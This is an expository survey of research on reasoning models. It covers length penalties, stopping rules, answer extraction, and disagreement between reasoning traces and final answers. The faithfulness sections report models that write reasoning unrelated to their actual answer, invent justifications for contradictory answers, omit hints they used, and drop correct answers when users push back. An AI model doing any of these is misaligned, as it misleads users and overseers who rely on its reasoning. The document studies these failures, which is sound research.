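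The training method can also distort the effect of the length penalty. GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. Suppose a model answers an easy question four times, always correctly, twice in 1,000 tokens and twice in 5,000. The rewards differ only because of the length penalty, so λ cancels out. However small λ is, the short responses get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Training then discourages the long correct answers as strongly as it would discourage wrong answers in a group that was half right.

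*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often makes models perform worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the question. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty falls equally on every token, including those in steps the model needed. Its proposed method adjusts the reward according to whether a response was correct and how long it was, and is meant to preserve exploration in short, correct responses.

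Another option is to penalize repetition. *ENTRA* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on entropy, which here measures how varied the tokens in a text are. The method excludes important tokens, judged by how confidently the model predicted them and how much attention they receive from later tokens. The reward is the entropy of the remaining tokens divided by its maximum possible value. Eight different tokens would score 1. If one token appeared four times among the eight and the other four were all different, the score would be 0.67. Long texts inevitably repeat common words, so the score also tends to favour short ones.

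Outputs from Qwen3-8B became 38% shorter on average on three English sets of mathematics problems and 54% shorter on three Chinese ones. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point in both languages, even though the reward formula contains no term for correctness. But the original model already scored at least 94% on five of the six sets, so these results are weak evidence about problems that need long reasoning.

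### Setting the length to suit the question

Developers can also train a model to follow a length given in the prompt, instead of applying a fixed penalty for length. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) rewarded a model for answering correctly and keeping to the requested length. Users could then smoothly trade off compute and accuracy, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better than GPT-4o when both reasoned at the same length.

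The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using these rewards to train a Korean reasoning model. The developers added "Think for maximum N tokens" to each question, with N chosen from five values between 1,024 and 16,384. They rewarded the model for matching the target for about 300 training steps, then treated the target as a maximum for about 100 more, to shorten the reasoning where possible. The original L1 training used targets of only 100 to 4,000 tokens, which may help explain why it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 13 points on the hard half of OptimalThinkingBench.

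When a model is trained to meet a target length, someone else has to choose the target. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the model to estimate a problem's difficulty itself. As an example of overthinking, they report that Qwen3-4B used 853 tokens to decide whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger, while GPT-4o used 13.

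They estimated each question's difficulty from the length of a model's answer to it, with a small addition if the answer was wrong, and limited the result to between 0.2 and 1.8. A right answer then earned 1 minus a penalty of

min(0.5, length/9,000) × (difficulty + 0.8).

This formula seems to work against Wan and colleagues' aim of letting the model reason for longer on hard questions. A right answer of 3,000 tokens would earn 0.67 on the easiest questions and only 0.13 on the hardest. They report that the trained model wrote far fewer redundant tokens without becoming less accurate. If they used the formula as printed, leniency on hard questions can't explain this result. Their difficulty score also relies on length, which is a poor measure of difficulty because overthinking lengthens answers to easy questions too. Caldarella and colleagues point out this weakness in similar methods.

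### Training on confident short reasoning

Huang and colleagues argue that models already have some sense of when to stop, but that the usual way of generating text hides it. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and the end-of-thinking marker may have a low probability at any one point even when the reasoning so far is good. Their method, SAGE, compares whole stretches of reasoning:

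1. Sample several possible next steps for each partial trace.
2. Score each extended trace by the average log-probability of its tokens, which is high when the model was confident throughout.
3. Keep the best few and extend them again.
4. Accept a trace when it ends with the end-of-thinking marker.

In an early test on 100 MATH-500 problems, a token-by-token version of this search raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-7B from 84% to 92% and cut its average output from 3,419 to 2,609 tokens. But the search generates several traces for every one it keeps, so it may not reduce total computation.

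SAGE-RL does that extra computation during training instead. In each group of eight responses to a question, two come from SAGE and six from ordinary sampling. The reward still depends only on correctness, but the SAGE responses are shorter and more often right, so the model learns to write like them. Training took 30.2 hours for the smallest model, compared with 27.1 for ordinary GRPO. After training, the models generate text in the usual way.

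These are some of the results, with two other methods of shortening reasoning, LC-R1 and AdaptThink, for comparison:

| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | none | 91.6% | 3,871 | 37.1% | 12,540 |
| R1-Distill-7B | LC-R1 | 87.3% | 2,076 | 35.7% | 7,458 |
| R1-Distill-7B | AdaptThink | 88.9% | 2,199 | 35.0% | 7,807 |
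| R1-Distill-7B | GRPO | 92.0% | 3,219 | 38.4% | 10,123 |
| R1-Distill-7B | SAGE with GRPO | 93.0% | 2,141 | 38.0% | 6,583 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 94.4% | 5,640 | 67.3% | 18,342 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 93.6% | 4,470 | 66.6% | 13,981 |
| Qwen3-8B | SAGE with GRPO | 95.0% | 3,015 | 66.6% | 10,052 |
| Qwen3-8B | SAGE with GSPO | 94.4% | 2,753 | 66.0% | 9,183 |

LC-R1 and AdaptThink made R1-Distill-7B less accurate on both tests. SAGE-RL saved about as many tokens and made it slightly more accurate. This is good evidence that shortening needn't damage a model if the short examples are also good. Ordinary GRPO shortened the reasoning too, by about a quarter for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, so further training with an outcome reward doesn't always make traces longer.

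The benefits were smaller for the strongest model. R1-Distill-1.5B gained about six points on AIME 2025, but Qwen3-8B lost 0.7 to 1.3 points there. On OlympiadBench, another set of hard problems, Qwen3-8B lost 1.2 points with one version of SAGE-RL and gained 0.1 with the other. Halving the tokens for a loss of about a point would suit many users, but the largest model in this comparison has only 8 billion parameters.

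### Stopping rules

A stopping rule needs no further training of the reasoning model. The simplest rule is a fixed budget, which ends every trace after the same number of tokens and makes the model answer. This cuts off traces that still need more steps, as happened in the earlier tests that ended every trace at the same fraction of its length.

*ThoughtTerminator* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) sets a different token limit for each question. A separate small model predicts the question's difficulty on a ten-point scale, and the limit is the average length of the shortest correct answers at that level. Every 250 tokens, or more often if the limit is low, the program inserts a message into the trace with the number of tokens used and the number left. It ends the reasoning if it finds an answer in the expected format, and makes the model answer when it reaches the limit.

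Excess tokens in this table are those beyond the shortest right answer that any of the tested models gave:

| Model | Excess tokens, normal | Excess tokens, with deadline | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 11,248 | 1,021 | 94% | 80% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 5,755 | 1,148 | 92% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 3,698 | 693 | 80% | 79% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 4,001 | 948 | 73% | 81% |
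| R1-Distill-1.5B | 4,262 | 882 | 50% | 80% |

The deadline removed most of the excess for every model, but QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. All five models ended up between 79% and 81%, although one has about twenty times as many parameters as another. The deadline may have limited them all to roughly the same questions, those with short solutions. The weaker models may have improved because they had often failed to finish without a deadline. Pu and colleagues conclude from other charts that performance mostly held up, but those charts count a question as solved if any of ten attempts was right, which can hide a drop in accuracy on a single attempt.

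Another rule is to stop when the answer is stable. After each step, the program forces the model to answer, and it ends the reasoning when the model gives the same answer K times in a row. This adapts to the question without predicting its difficulty, but every check requires a short extra generation.

A probe avoids that overhead. It is a small formula that converts the model's internal numbers at the end of a sentence into a score between 0 and 1. The program stops the trace when the score passes a threshold, and a lower threshold saves more tokens. Datta and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the answer the model would give now matches the one it would give after its full trace. For comparison, they also stopped traces using a random score drawn after each sentence.

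On Qwen3-4B, the probes saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than two points. On numerical questions, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about four points. When the task was to write a search query, stopping 200 tokens early still produced queries very similar to the full-length ones. Random stopping did worse for the same saving. This comparison is important because, when half of a trace is unnecessary, even a poor rule will often stop the model without harming the answer.

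One probe trained on all four kinds of task did about as well as a separate probe for each. This suggests that the model's internal state contains a general signal that its answer has settled. Using a probe requires access to that internal state, so customers of most commercial models can't add one themselves.

A stopping rule can also use entropy, if the entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its answer and not the variety of its words. If a model gives each of four options a 25% chance, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, and the rule might stop the model there. As with a stable answer, an answer with low entropy may still be wrong.

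### Keeping the right answer

Saving tokens is easier than preventing harmful overthinking. To prevent it, a stopping rule would have to end the reasoning while the answer was right and let it continue while the answer was wrong.

The invented train example shows why this is hard. The forced answers were 105, 95, 95, 135 and 135, and the right answer was 95. A rule that stops after two identical answers in a row would stop at 95, before the model makes its mistake. Now suppose another trace gives 105, 135, 135, 95 and 95, because the model makes the subtraction error first and then corrects it. The same rule would stop at 135, before the correction. The rule can't distinguish the two cases because it checks only whether consecutive answers match, not whether they are right.

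A perfect version of Datta and colleagues' probe wouldn't help with the first trace either, because they trained the probes to predict the model's own final answer, which is 135 in this trace. The probe would let the reasoning continue past 95 and stop it as soon as the answer became 135. This would save tokens, but the model would still give every wrong answer it gives without the probe.

Caldarella and colleagues tested the stable-answer rule on their image-reading models and measured harmful overthinking as well as length:

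| Rule | Accuracy | Steps | Harmful-overthinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Stop after 5 unchanged steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Stop after 2 unchanged steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

Early stopping cut the average length by 48% and 70%, but the reported rate of harmful overthinking went up. In principle, this could happen if a model finds the right answer, abandons it and later returns to it, because stopping before it returns turns a success into a harmful case.

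But the reported rise is too large for that. By definition, accuracy plus the harmful rate is the share of questions with a right forced answer somewhere in the trace. Cutting a trace short can't add right answers to it, so the sum can't go up. Yet it is 76.6% without early stopping and 82.7% with the five-step rule. On the same traces, if accuracy were 64.3%, the harmful rate could be at most 12.3%. The tests may have used different traces or counted cases differently.

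Early stopping lowered accuracy by 2.2 and 3.3 points, so it prevented more right answers than it saved. This supports Caldarella and colleagues' conclusion that shortening the reasoning doesn't by itself make it more reliable, whatever the true harmful rate was.

They also compared DualMind-VLM, which learned to choose whether to reason at all, with VL-Rethinker, which learned to reason more. DualMind-VLM wrote fewer steps on average (11.2 compared with 23.4) and had a lower harmful rate (8.6% compared with 11.1%), with almost the same accuracy (66.3% compared with 66.6%). The models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that training can reduce both problems.

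A stopping rule can raise accuracy only if further reasoning would have made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. At the rates in the *REIN* results described earlier, more than about 92% of the answers at the stopping point would already have to be correct. A less reliable rule may still be worth using to save tokens, but it would lower accuracy.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) therefore measures surplus length and lost accuracy separately. A method is on the Pareto frontier if no other method beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. All three rules in the table above are on the frontier, since each faster rule is also less accurate, and the choice between them depends on how much a mistake matters.

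An outside reader can sometimes supply information that the model lacks. In *Beyond Model Scaling*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model to follow feedback from a person or another model. Their system pauses the reasoning model whenever it writes a word such as "wait". The person or other model then judges whether the reasoning is sound and complete, and tells the reasoning model to stop, continue or correct something. On AIME 2024, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the system was 7.19 points more accurate than QwQ-32B and reasoned 81% less.

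The token limit probably helped the system, because a model that writes as much as QwQ-32B would often reach it before answering. The outside model has 72 billion parameters, more than twice as many as QwQ-32B, and using it to read the output takes more compute. It has no answer key, so it can approve a wrong answer or reject a right one.

During training, however, the answer key is available, and *Know When to Stop* (2026) uses it to target harmful overthinking. The method divides a trace into segments and gives full credit to the first one that reaches the right answer. Each later segment that confirms the answer gets less credit, for example a half and then a quarter, down to a set minimum. If the model moves away from the right answer, every token in that stretch gets a penalty, which grows as the stretch continues.

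In the train example, segment-by-segment training would give step 1 full credit for reaching 95, and give steps 3 and 4 a growing penalty for replacing it with 135. An ordinary outcome reward would give the whole trace zero and so discourage step 1 along with the rest. But segment-by-segment training would also give full credit to a lucky guess, and penalize a model for abandoning that guess after working through the problem properly.

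## When the reasoning and the stated answer disagree

In the train example, the trace and the response both end on 135, so the model's answer is clear even though it is wrong. In other outputs, the trace points to one answer and the response gives another, so anyone grading or using the output has to decide which to treat as the model's answer.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Sometimes a model reaches one answer in its reasoning trace and gives another in its response. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports an example from Qwen3-32B. After the model correctly answered a question about where tonsil tissue is found, the user asked, "Are you sure?" The model went through the options again in a new trace and reached the correct answer, C, but its response gave D.

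In other outputs, the steps support one answer but the last line gives another. *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1. The model was multiplying two large numbers, and its last step was to add 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180. The sum is 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote 159,973,389,714,262, a wrong product that the researchers had put in the prompt.

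A trace can also contain several answers with no final choice between them. For the train question, it might end, "Counting gives 95, subtracting gives 135, and I can't find a mistake in either." Responses can have the same fault. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which tests models that read images, describes a response in which a white-haired person is item 4 in a list but "the fifth" in the conclusion. Under its marking guide, a response isn't penalized for giving one answer and then explicitly correcting it, because only one answer is left at the end.

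### How often it happens

Reported rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things as disagreement. Han, Lee and Do (2026) report some of the lowest in *RFEval*. They used OpenAI's o3 to identify which answer the trace, the explanation in the response, and the final answer each supported. They counted an output as inconsistent if the answer changed between these parts without a stated reason. The rate was 0.9% for Qwen3-32B and 7.4% for R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The second model's rate was 12.1% on mathematics and 34.0% on judging whether a scientific paper deserved acceptance.

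Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, found higher rates in four small models that read images, which they had trained with rewards for right answers and correct formatting. For the three models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, the trace and the answer were inconsistent in 8% to 33% of outputs, depending on the benchmark. The fourth, with 2 billion parameters, reached 100% on one set of puzzles. But Cao and colleagues also counted a trace as inconsistent if it contained no answer, and this model may often have written traces with little content, so the 100% doesn't mean that every trace contradicted its answer.

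When the two disagreed, the stated answer was right more often than the one in the trace. This is to be expected, because the training reward depended only on the stated answer. The inconsistency persisted throughout training and often grew. When Cao and colleagues added a reward for consistency, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistency rate on the puzzles fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.6%. The smallest model, however, became both less consistent and less accurate on one mathematics benchmark.

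*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) also found a wide range of inconsistency rates in newer models, from 0% to 26%. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to check outputs from Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b on several safety tests. Most of the flagged outputs had very little reasoning or none, and only a few reversed their conclusion. The 26% rate came from Gemini, but Google supplies only a summary of Gemini's trace, so its reasoning may have looked thinner than it was.

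The same difficulty arises in one of the reversals, where Gemini had to say which stage of its development a text came from. The summary of its reasoning pointed to pretraining until the last paragraph, which pointed to an evaluation, but Gemini then answered pretraining. The full trace may have returned to pretraining before it ended.

Direct contradictions are therefore probably much less common than the highest figures suggest. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) supports this with measurements of steps where the written reasoning didn't match the answer indicated by the model's internal activity. In 58% of these steps, the model had already settled on an answer and kept writing plausible-looking reasoning. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, so they look more like surplus reasoning than contradictions of the answer.

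### Changing the reasoning

Even when the reasoning and the answer agree, the answer may not depend on the reasoning. Researchers have tested this by changing the reasoning and checking what the model does next.

Cui and colleagues took correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and changed digits in the results at the end of calculations, but left the steps alone. They gave five reasoning models each question with its altered trace, which they introduced with the words "Below is your previous thought." A score of 0.5 means a model completely resisted the altered result, and 1 means it completely adopted it. On word problems with one changed digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50.

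Telling the models that the earlier thinking was wrong didn't reliably help. R1's score improved, falling to 0.83, while Kimi's and Doubao's stayed at 1.00 and o3-mini's got worse, rising to 0.75. The models detected larger changes to the numbers more easily.

The test used only six word problems, and R1 gave no final answer on three of them. The altered reasoning was also part of the user's message, which may be why the models followed it. The results therefore don't show that the models would follow a similar error in reasoning they were generating themselves.

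Also in 2025, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif tried the reverse in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*. They had three open models work on AIME 2024 problems, inserted the correct solution after each stretch of reasoning as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. All three models often questioned or discarded the solution, and some then gave a wrong answer. On one problem, none of the models confidently reached the right answer even with the solution inserted. In another case, a model accepted the answer only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, and gave its limited time as a reason.

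Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues don't give an overall rejection rate, so it is unclear how often this happened. Some checking is also reasonable, because the models had no indication that the inserted solution was correct. But together with the results of Cui and colleagues, their results suggest that a model may reject a correct result as well as adopt a wrong one it could have corrected.

Han and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 7,186 questions and twelve open models. They started each model's trace with flawed reasoning that argued for a different answer from the model's original one. The model then continued the trace and wrote a response. They counted a result as faithful only if the original and new outputs were both consistent and the inserted text changed the answer in the trace or the response.

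Suppose a model originally answers 95 to the train question, and the inserted reasoning argues for 135. These are some of the possible results:

| Answer in the rest of the trace | Answer in the response | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 135 | yes |
| 135 | 95, with no explanation | no |
| 95, with no mention of the inserted error | 95 | no |
| 95, after pointing out the inserted error | 95 | no, because nothing changed |

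Overall, 49.7% of the cases counted as unfaithful, but only those in the second row involve a disagreement between the trace and the response. The last row describes what most users would want a model to do, yet it still counts as a failure. For Magistral-Small, a lack of change accounted for about 75% of the failures, so its low score of 26.1% may partly reflect resistance to bad reasoning.

For most models, the main problem was an unexplained change after the insertion. In gpt-oss-120b, 86% of these changes came right after the inserted text, as in the third row. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 63% came between the rest of the trace and the explanation in the response, which is closer to the second row.

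Removing a model's reasoning often affects its answer less than replacing it with different reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), replacing the written reasoning with dots changed no more than 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Reasoning that argued for the opposite answer changed them much more readily. The models seem to have formed an answer before they wrote the reasoning, but the reasoning could still change it.

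### When the user objects

Li and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning and stated answer disagree more often when a user challenges the model. After each first answer, they sent eight objections that contained no new evidence, such as expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer. When the model first changed a right answer to a wrong one, they checked whether the reasoning trace still supported the right answer.

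For Qwen3-32B, it did in 50.7% of cases on general-knowledge questions, 50.0% on MMLU-Pro, and 32% on GSM8K, which had only 25 cases. GPT-4o checked 100 of the traces classed as right and found the same answer in 86. In 13 it found no clear conclusion, so some of these traces may never have settled on an answer.

With reasoning off, the text before the answer still supported the right option in only 12.8% of cases on the general-knowledge questions. Reasoning made the model less likely to switch to a wrong answer overall. It switched on 12.0% of questions with reasoning on, compared with 30.1% with it off. But when it did switch with reasoning on, the trace and the response were more likely to disagree.

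Li and colleagues also measured which option letter the model was most likely to write immediately after the trace. When the trace was right and the response wrong, that letter was correct in 84% of cases. A forced answer at the end of a trace can therefore differ from the answer in the model's normal response, which is another reason to be cautious about measurements based on forced answers.

### Consistent arguments for contradictory answers

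A trace and a response can agree and still be unreliable. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. The models answered each question separately, ten times, with no added hints or changes to their reasoning.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to compare the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

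Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. The share of pairs counted ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget to 13.5% for GPT-4o mini. Raising Claude's budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens slightly increased its share. On some questions, Claude declined to answer for lack of information with the small budget but made up reasons for a yes or a no with the large one.

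One interpretation is that the arguments justify an answer the model already leaned towards. The wording of a question might instead affect which facts the model recalls. Either way, comparing the trace with the response wouldn't reveal the problem, because each output makes sense on its own.

### Which answer counts

In this invented output for the train question, three ways of choosing the answer give three results. The trace reads, "From 9:40 to 10:40 is 60 minutes, and from 10:40 to 11:15 is another 35. That makes 105 minutes," and the response reads, "The journey takes 135 minutes." Using the response gives 135, using the last answer in the trace gives 105, and adding up the steps correctly gives 95.

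The answer in the response is usually the best one to score, because it is what the user receives and because graders can apply the same standard to models whose traces are hidden. Accepting a right answer from either the trace or the response would give the model two chances. On a question with four options, a model that guessed a different option in each would be marked right half the time instead of a quarter.

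Scoring the response can mislead if the score is meant to measure reasoning, since a correct response may follow a trace that supports a wrong answer. It can also make a model look less capable than it is. When R1 gave no final answer in the tests by Cui and colleagues, its trace still contained a fairly complete solution. Marking that output wrong is fair, since the user received no answer, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the problem.

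Someone acting on advice should also start from the response, but a disagreement with the trace is a good reason to check the answer another way. The trace may also mention influences that the response leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined answers to questions that contained hints. It reports that the trace acknowledged a hint when the response did not in 55.4% of cases, and that the reverse happened in 0.5%. Longer reasoning did not meaningfully change the first rate.

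Switching to the trace's answer whenever it disagrees with the stated answer is risky. Li and colleagues tried rewriting Qwen3-32B's responses to match the answer in the trace. On the general-knowledge questions, the rewrite made a right answer wrong in 56% of the cases where they used it and corrected a wrong one in 13%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points overall, and by 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro. They attribute this to wrong suggestions from the user, which also appeared in the trace and ended up in the rewritten responses.

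The last answer in the trace is more useful for finding where an error occurred. If the trace ends on 95 and the response gives 135, the model changed the answer while writing the response, and stopping the reasoning earlier might not help. But the model may have been rejecting the last answer it mentioned, which is also a problem for extraction rules. If the vendor supplies only a summary of the trace, the model's actual last answer may be missing.

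The answer that the steps support is the most useful one for diagnosing an error, because it helps distinguish a bad method from a slip in writing down the result. In the invented output above, the method was right and the addition was wrong. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a way to test which answer the steps support, developed for explanations of students' errors. The test hides the final answer and instructs a model to finish the reasoning by following the existing logic, even if it is mistaken.

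The model that finishes the reasoning may correct an error in it anyway. Given the faulty subtraction from the original train example, 1115 − 940 = 175, it might use 60 minutes to the hour and answer 95, although the steps were leading to 135. Some traces also contain too little reasoning to support any answer. Even when the steps clearly support an answer, they may not be the reason the model gave it, as the contradictory arguments about the river and the salt flat suggest.

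## Asking a model to state the final answer

Even when the answer in the response is the one that counts, researchers still have to find it. Fixed rules often fail at this, so researchers also give the output to a second language model and ask it to extract or judge the answer. The second model handles far more phrasings than fixed rules do, but unlike them, it can also produce its own answer to the question instead of using the one in the output.

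### What the second model sees

Three methods are common, and they differ mainly in what the second model receives:

| Method | Question | Output | Correct answer | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer regeneration | yes | yes | no | a short answer |
| Extractor | usually | yes | no | an answer taken from the output, or "no valid answer" |
| Judge | usually | all or part | yes | correct or incorrect, sometimes invalid |

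Answer regeneration, as Jo and colleagues propose it, works like this:

1. The reasoning model answers the question as usual.
2. A model with reasoning off, normally the same one, receives the original prompt and the whole output, followed by "Answer:".
3. For a multiple-choice question, a program compares the probabilities of the option letters as the next token and takes the likeliest. For other questions, the model writes a few words and the program removes any leftover formatting.

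Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters worked poorly in Verma's test, where the model had not yet reasoned about the question. Here, the prompt already contains the reasoning and ends where the answer letter comes next.

An extractor only has to find the answer in the output. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained small models to do this in *xFinder*. The extractor receives the question, the output, the type of answer (such as an option letter or a number) and the permitted answers. It returns one answer or "[No valid answer]", and a program compares the result with the answer key.

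A judge model finds the final answer in an output and compares it with the standard answer in one step. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the official prompt for CompassVerifier, a model trained as a judge. The prompt contains the problem, the standard answer and the output, with instructions to reply A (correct), B (incorrect) or C (invalid) and to ignore faulty reasoning if the final answer is right.

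In the train example, the response ends, "The journey takes 135 minutes, not 95." Regeneration and extraction should both return 135, and a judge given the reference answer 95 should reject the output. But a regenerator might redo the subtraction and return 95, an extractor might copy the wrong number, and a judge might accept the output because 95 appears in it.

### How much regeneration gained

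Jo and colleagues compared regeneration on MMLU with the best fixed rule for each model. The last column here is calculated from their figures for traces that ran out of tokens. It gives the most that a model's score could rise if regeneration got every unfinished trace right:

| Model | Best rule | Regeneration | Gain | Most that unfinished traces could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 5.0 | 1.8 |
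| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8% | 68.8% | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 80.7% | 3.1 | 5.1 |

Jo and colleagues report that regeneration did much better than the best rules on unfinished traces. Those traces could account for the whole gain in four of the five models, but some of Qwen3-32B's gain must have come from finished outputs.

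Jo and colleagues also checked whether the second call read the output correctly, which a higher score doesn't show. They took 300 outputs on which the rule and regeneration disagreed, and labelled by hand the answer that each trace gave. Regeneration matched these labels far more often than the rules did. This is better evidence than the scores, because the labels record what the model concluded, whether or not it was right. But the results leave out outputs with no definite answer or with several, where a second call has the most freedom to invent something.

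On MMLU-Pro, regeneration beat the best rule by 0.3 points (R1-Llama-8B) to 8.1 points (R1-Qwen3-8B). On GSM8K it did better for four models, but Qwen3-8B scored 91.9% with a fixed rule and 91.1% with regeneration. When Jo and colleagues checked GSM8K outputs on which the methods disagreed, the regenerated answer was right in 16.3% of cases, the rule's answer in 6.1%, and neither in the remaining 77.6%.

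### Reading or solving

A regenerator sees the question, so it may answer the question itself instead of stating the answer in the output. Qwen3-32B gets 78.4% of MMLU questions right without reasoning, so it could ignore its unclear outputs and still do well.

Jo and colleagues repeated the test with other models as regenerators, including some with about a billion parameters or fewer:

| Regenerator | On Qwen3-32B's outputs | On R1-Llama-8B's outputs |
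|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 86.9% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 86.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.3% | 68.9% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 87.0% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.4% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.1% | 72.1% |

The small regenerators must mostly have read the answers from the text they were given, because they could not have scored 86% by solving the questions. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives 57.45% for the base version of Qwen3-0.6B on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned version of MMLU. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the 1B model 34.2% on Global MMLU-Lite, a multilingual relative of MMLU, and 14.7% on MMLU-Pro. These tests aren't quite the same, but the scores are too far below 86% for that to matter.

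That doesn't settle where the gain over fixed rules came from. If a rule found nothing in 7% of outputs, and a regenerator ignored those outputs and answered the questions itself with 57% success, it would add four points, about as much as Qwen3-0.6B added to the best rule's score for Qwen3-32B. This explanation fits Gemma less well because, with 34% success, it would have to answer about 14% of the questions itself to produce its gain of 4.8 points.

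R1-Llama-8B's outputs show clearer signs that some models solved the problems instead of just reading the answers. The small models and R1-Llama-8B itself all scored between 67% and 69% on these outputs, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reached about 72%. If the Qwen models were just better at reading, they should also have pulled ahead on Qwen3-32B's outputs, where the larger one beat Gemma by only 0.2 points. It seems likelier that the stronger models corrected some of R1-Llama-8B's mistakes, though its outputs may be harder to read. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both calls, because giving the final answer is part of what they want to test. This also prevents a strong model's knowledge from raising a weak model's score.

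Unfinished traces remain an uncertain case because they made up only 2.8% of Qwen3-32B's outputs, too few to affect these scores much. If a large regenerator solved 70% of these problems itself and a small one solved 40%, their overall scores would differ by less than a point. Scoring the small regenerators on unfinished traces alone would be a better test. Even then, a regenerated answer to an unfinished trace is a forced early answer that the user never received.

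### Removing the question or the answer

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, tested directly what a model uses when it states an answer. They collected ten traces for each of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, altered them, and gave them back to the model that wrote them. To stop it from reasoning further, they ended the prompt with "Thus, the answer is". These are the results for gpt-oss-120b:

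| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and full trace | 91.3% |
| Full trace, no question | 89.3% |
| Question and trace, with the right answer masked throughout | 73.3% |
| Masked trace, no question | 63.7% |
| Question, no trace | 4.0% |

Including the question added only two points when the model had the full trace, but almost ten when the answer was masked. This suggests that the model uses the question when the trace has no answer to copy.

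The model often has little left to work out even when the right answer is masked throughout the trace, which helps explain the 73.3%. In one trace, the model finds two number bases, 21 and 49, and adds them to get 70. Masking the 70 still leaves 21 + 49, and finishing that sum takes more than copying but is much easier than solving the whole problem.

How the second call asks for the answer also matters. Without a reasoning trace, the three models in the study scored 0%, 4% and 0% on AIME when they had to answer immediately, but two of them reached 28% and 46% when they could write freely. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the models still scored 36% to 47% when they had to answer immediately. So requiring a short answer mostly keeps a model from solving the problem itself in the second call on competition mathematics, but not on multiple-choice tests like the ones where regeneration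 gained most.

Shuffling the lines of gpt-oss-120b's traces lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. If the order of the lines matters so little, a second model asked for the final answer may return one that the reasoning considered and dropped. Chen, Liao and colleagues scored answers against the key, so they would have counted a right answer as a success even if the reasoning had abandoned it. They also inserted "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the right answer appeared, and accuracy stayed at 91.3%. But 123 had nothing to do with the working, and a rival answer with steps that lead to it, like 135 in the train example, would be harder to ignore.

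### Hiding the question from the extractor

An extractor that never sees the question is less likely to solve it. *APR* (2026) omits the question from its prompt for a related task. The extractor receives a trace and its final answer, and must return an exact copy of the first sentence in which the model reaches that answer, or "NULL" if there isn't one. A program can then check that the sentence occurs in the trace. Exact copying and the "NULL" option would also suit an extractor that looks for the final answer.

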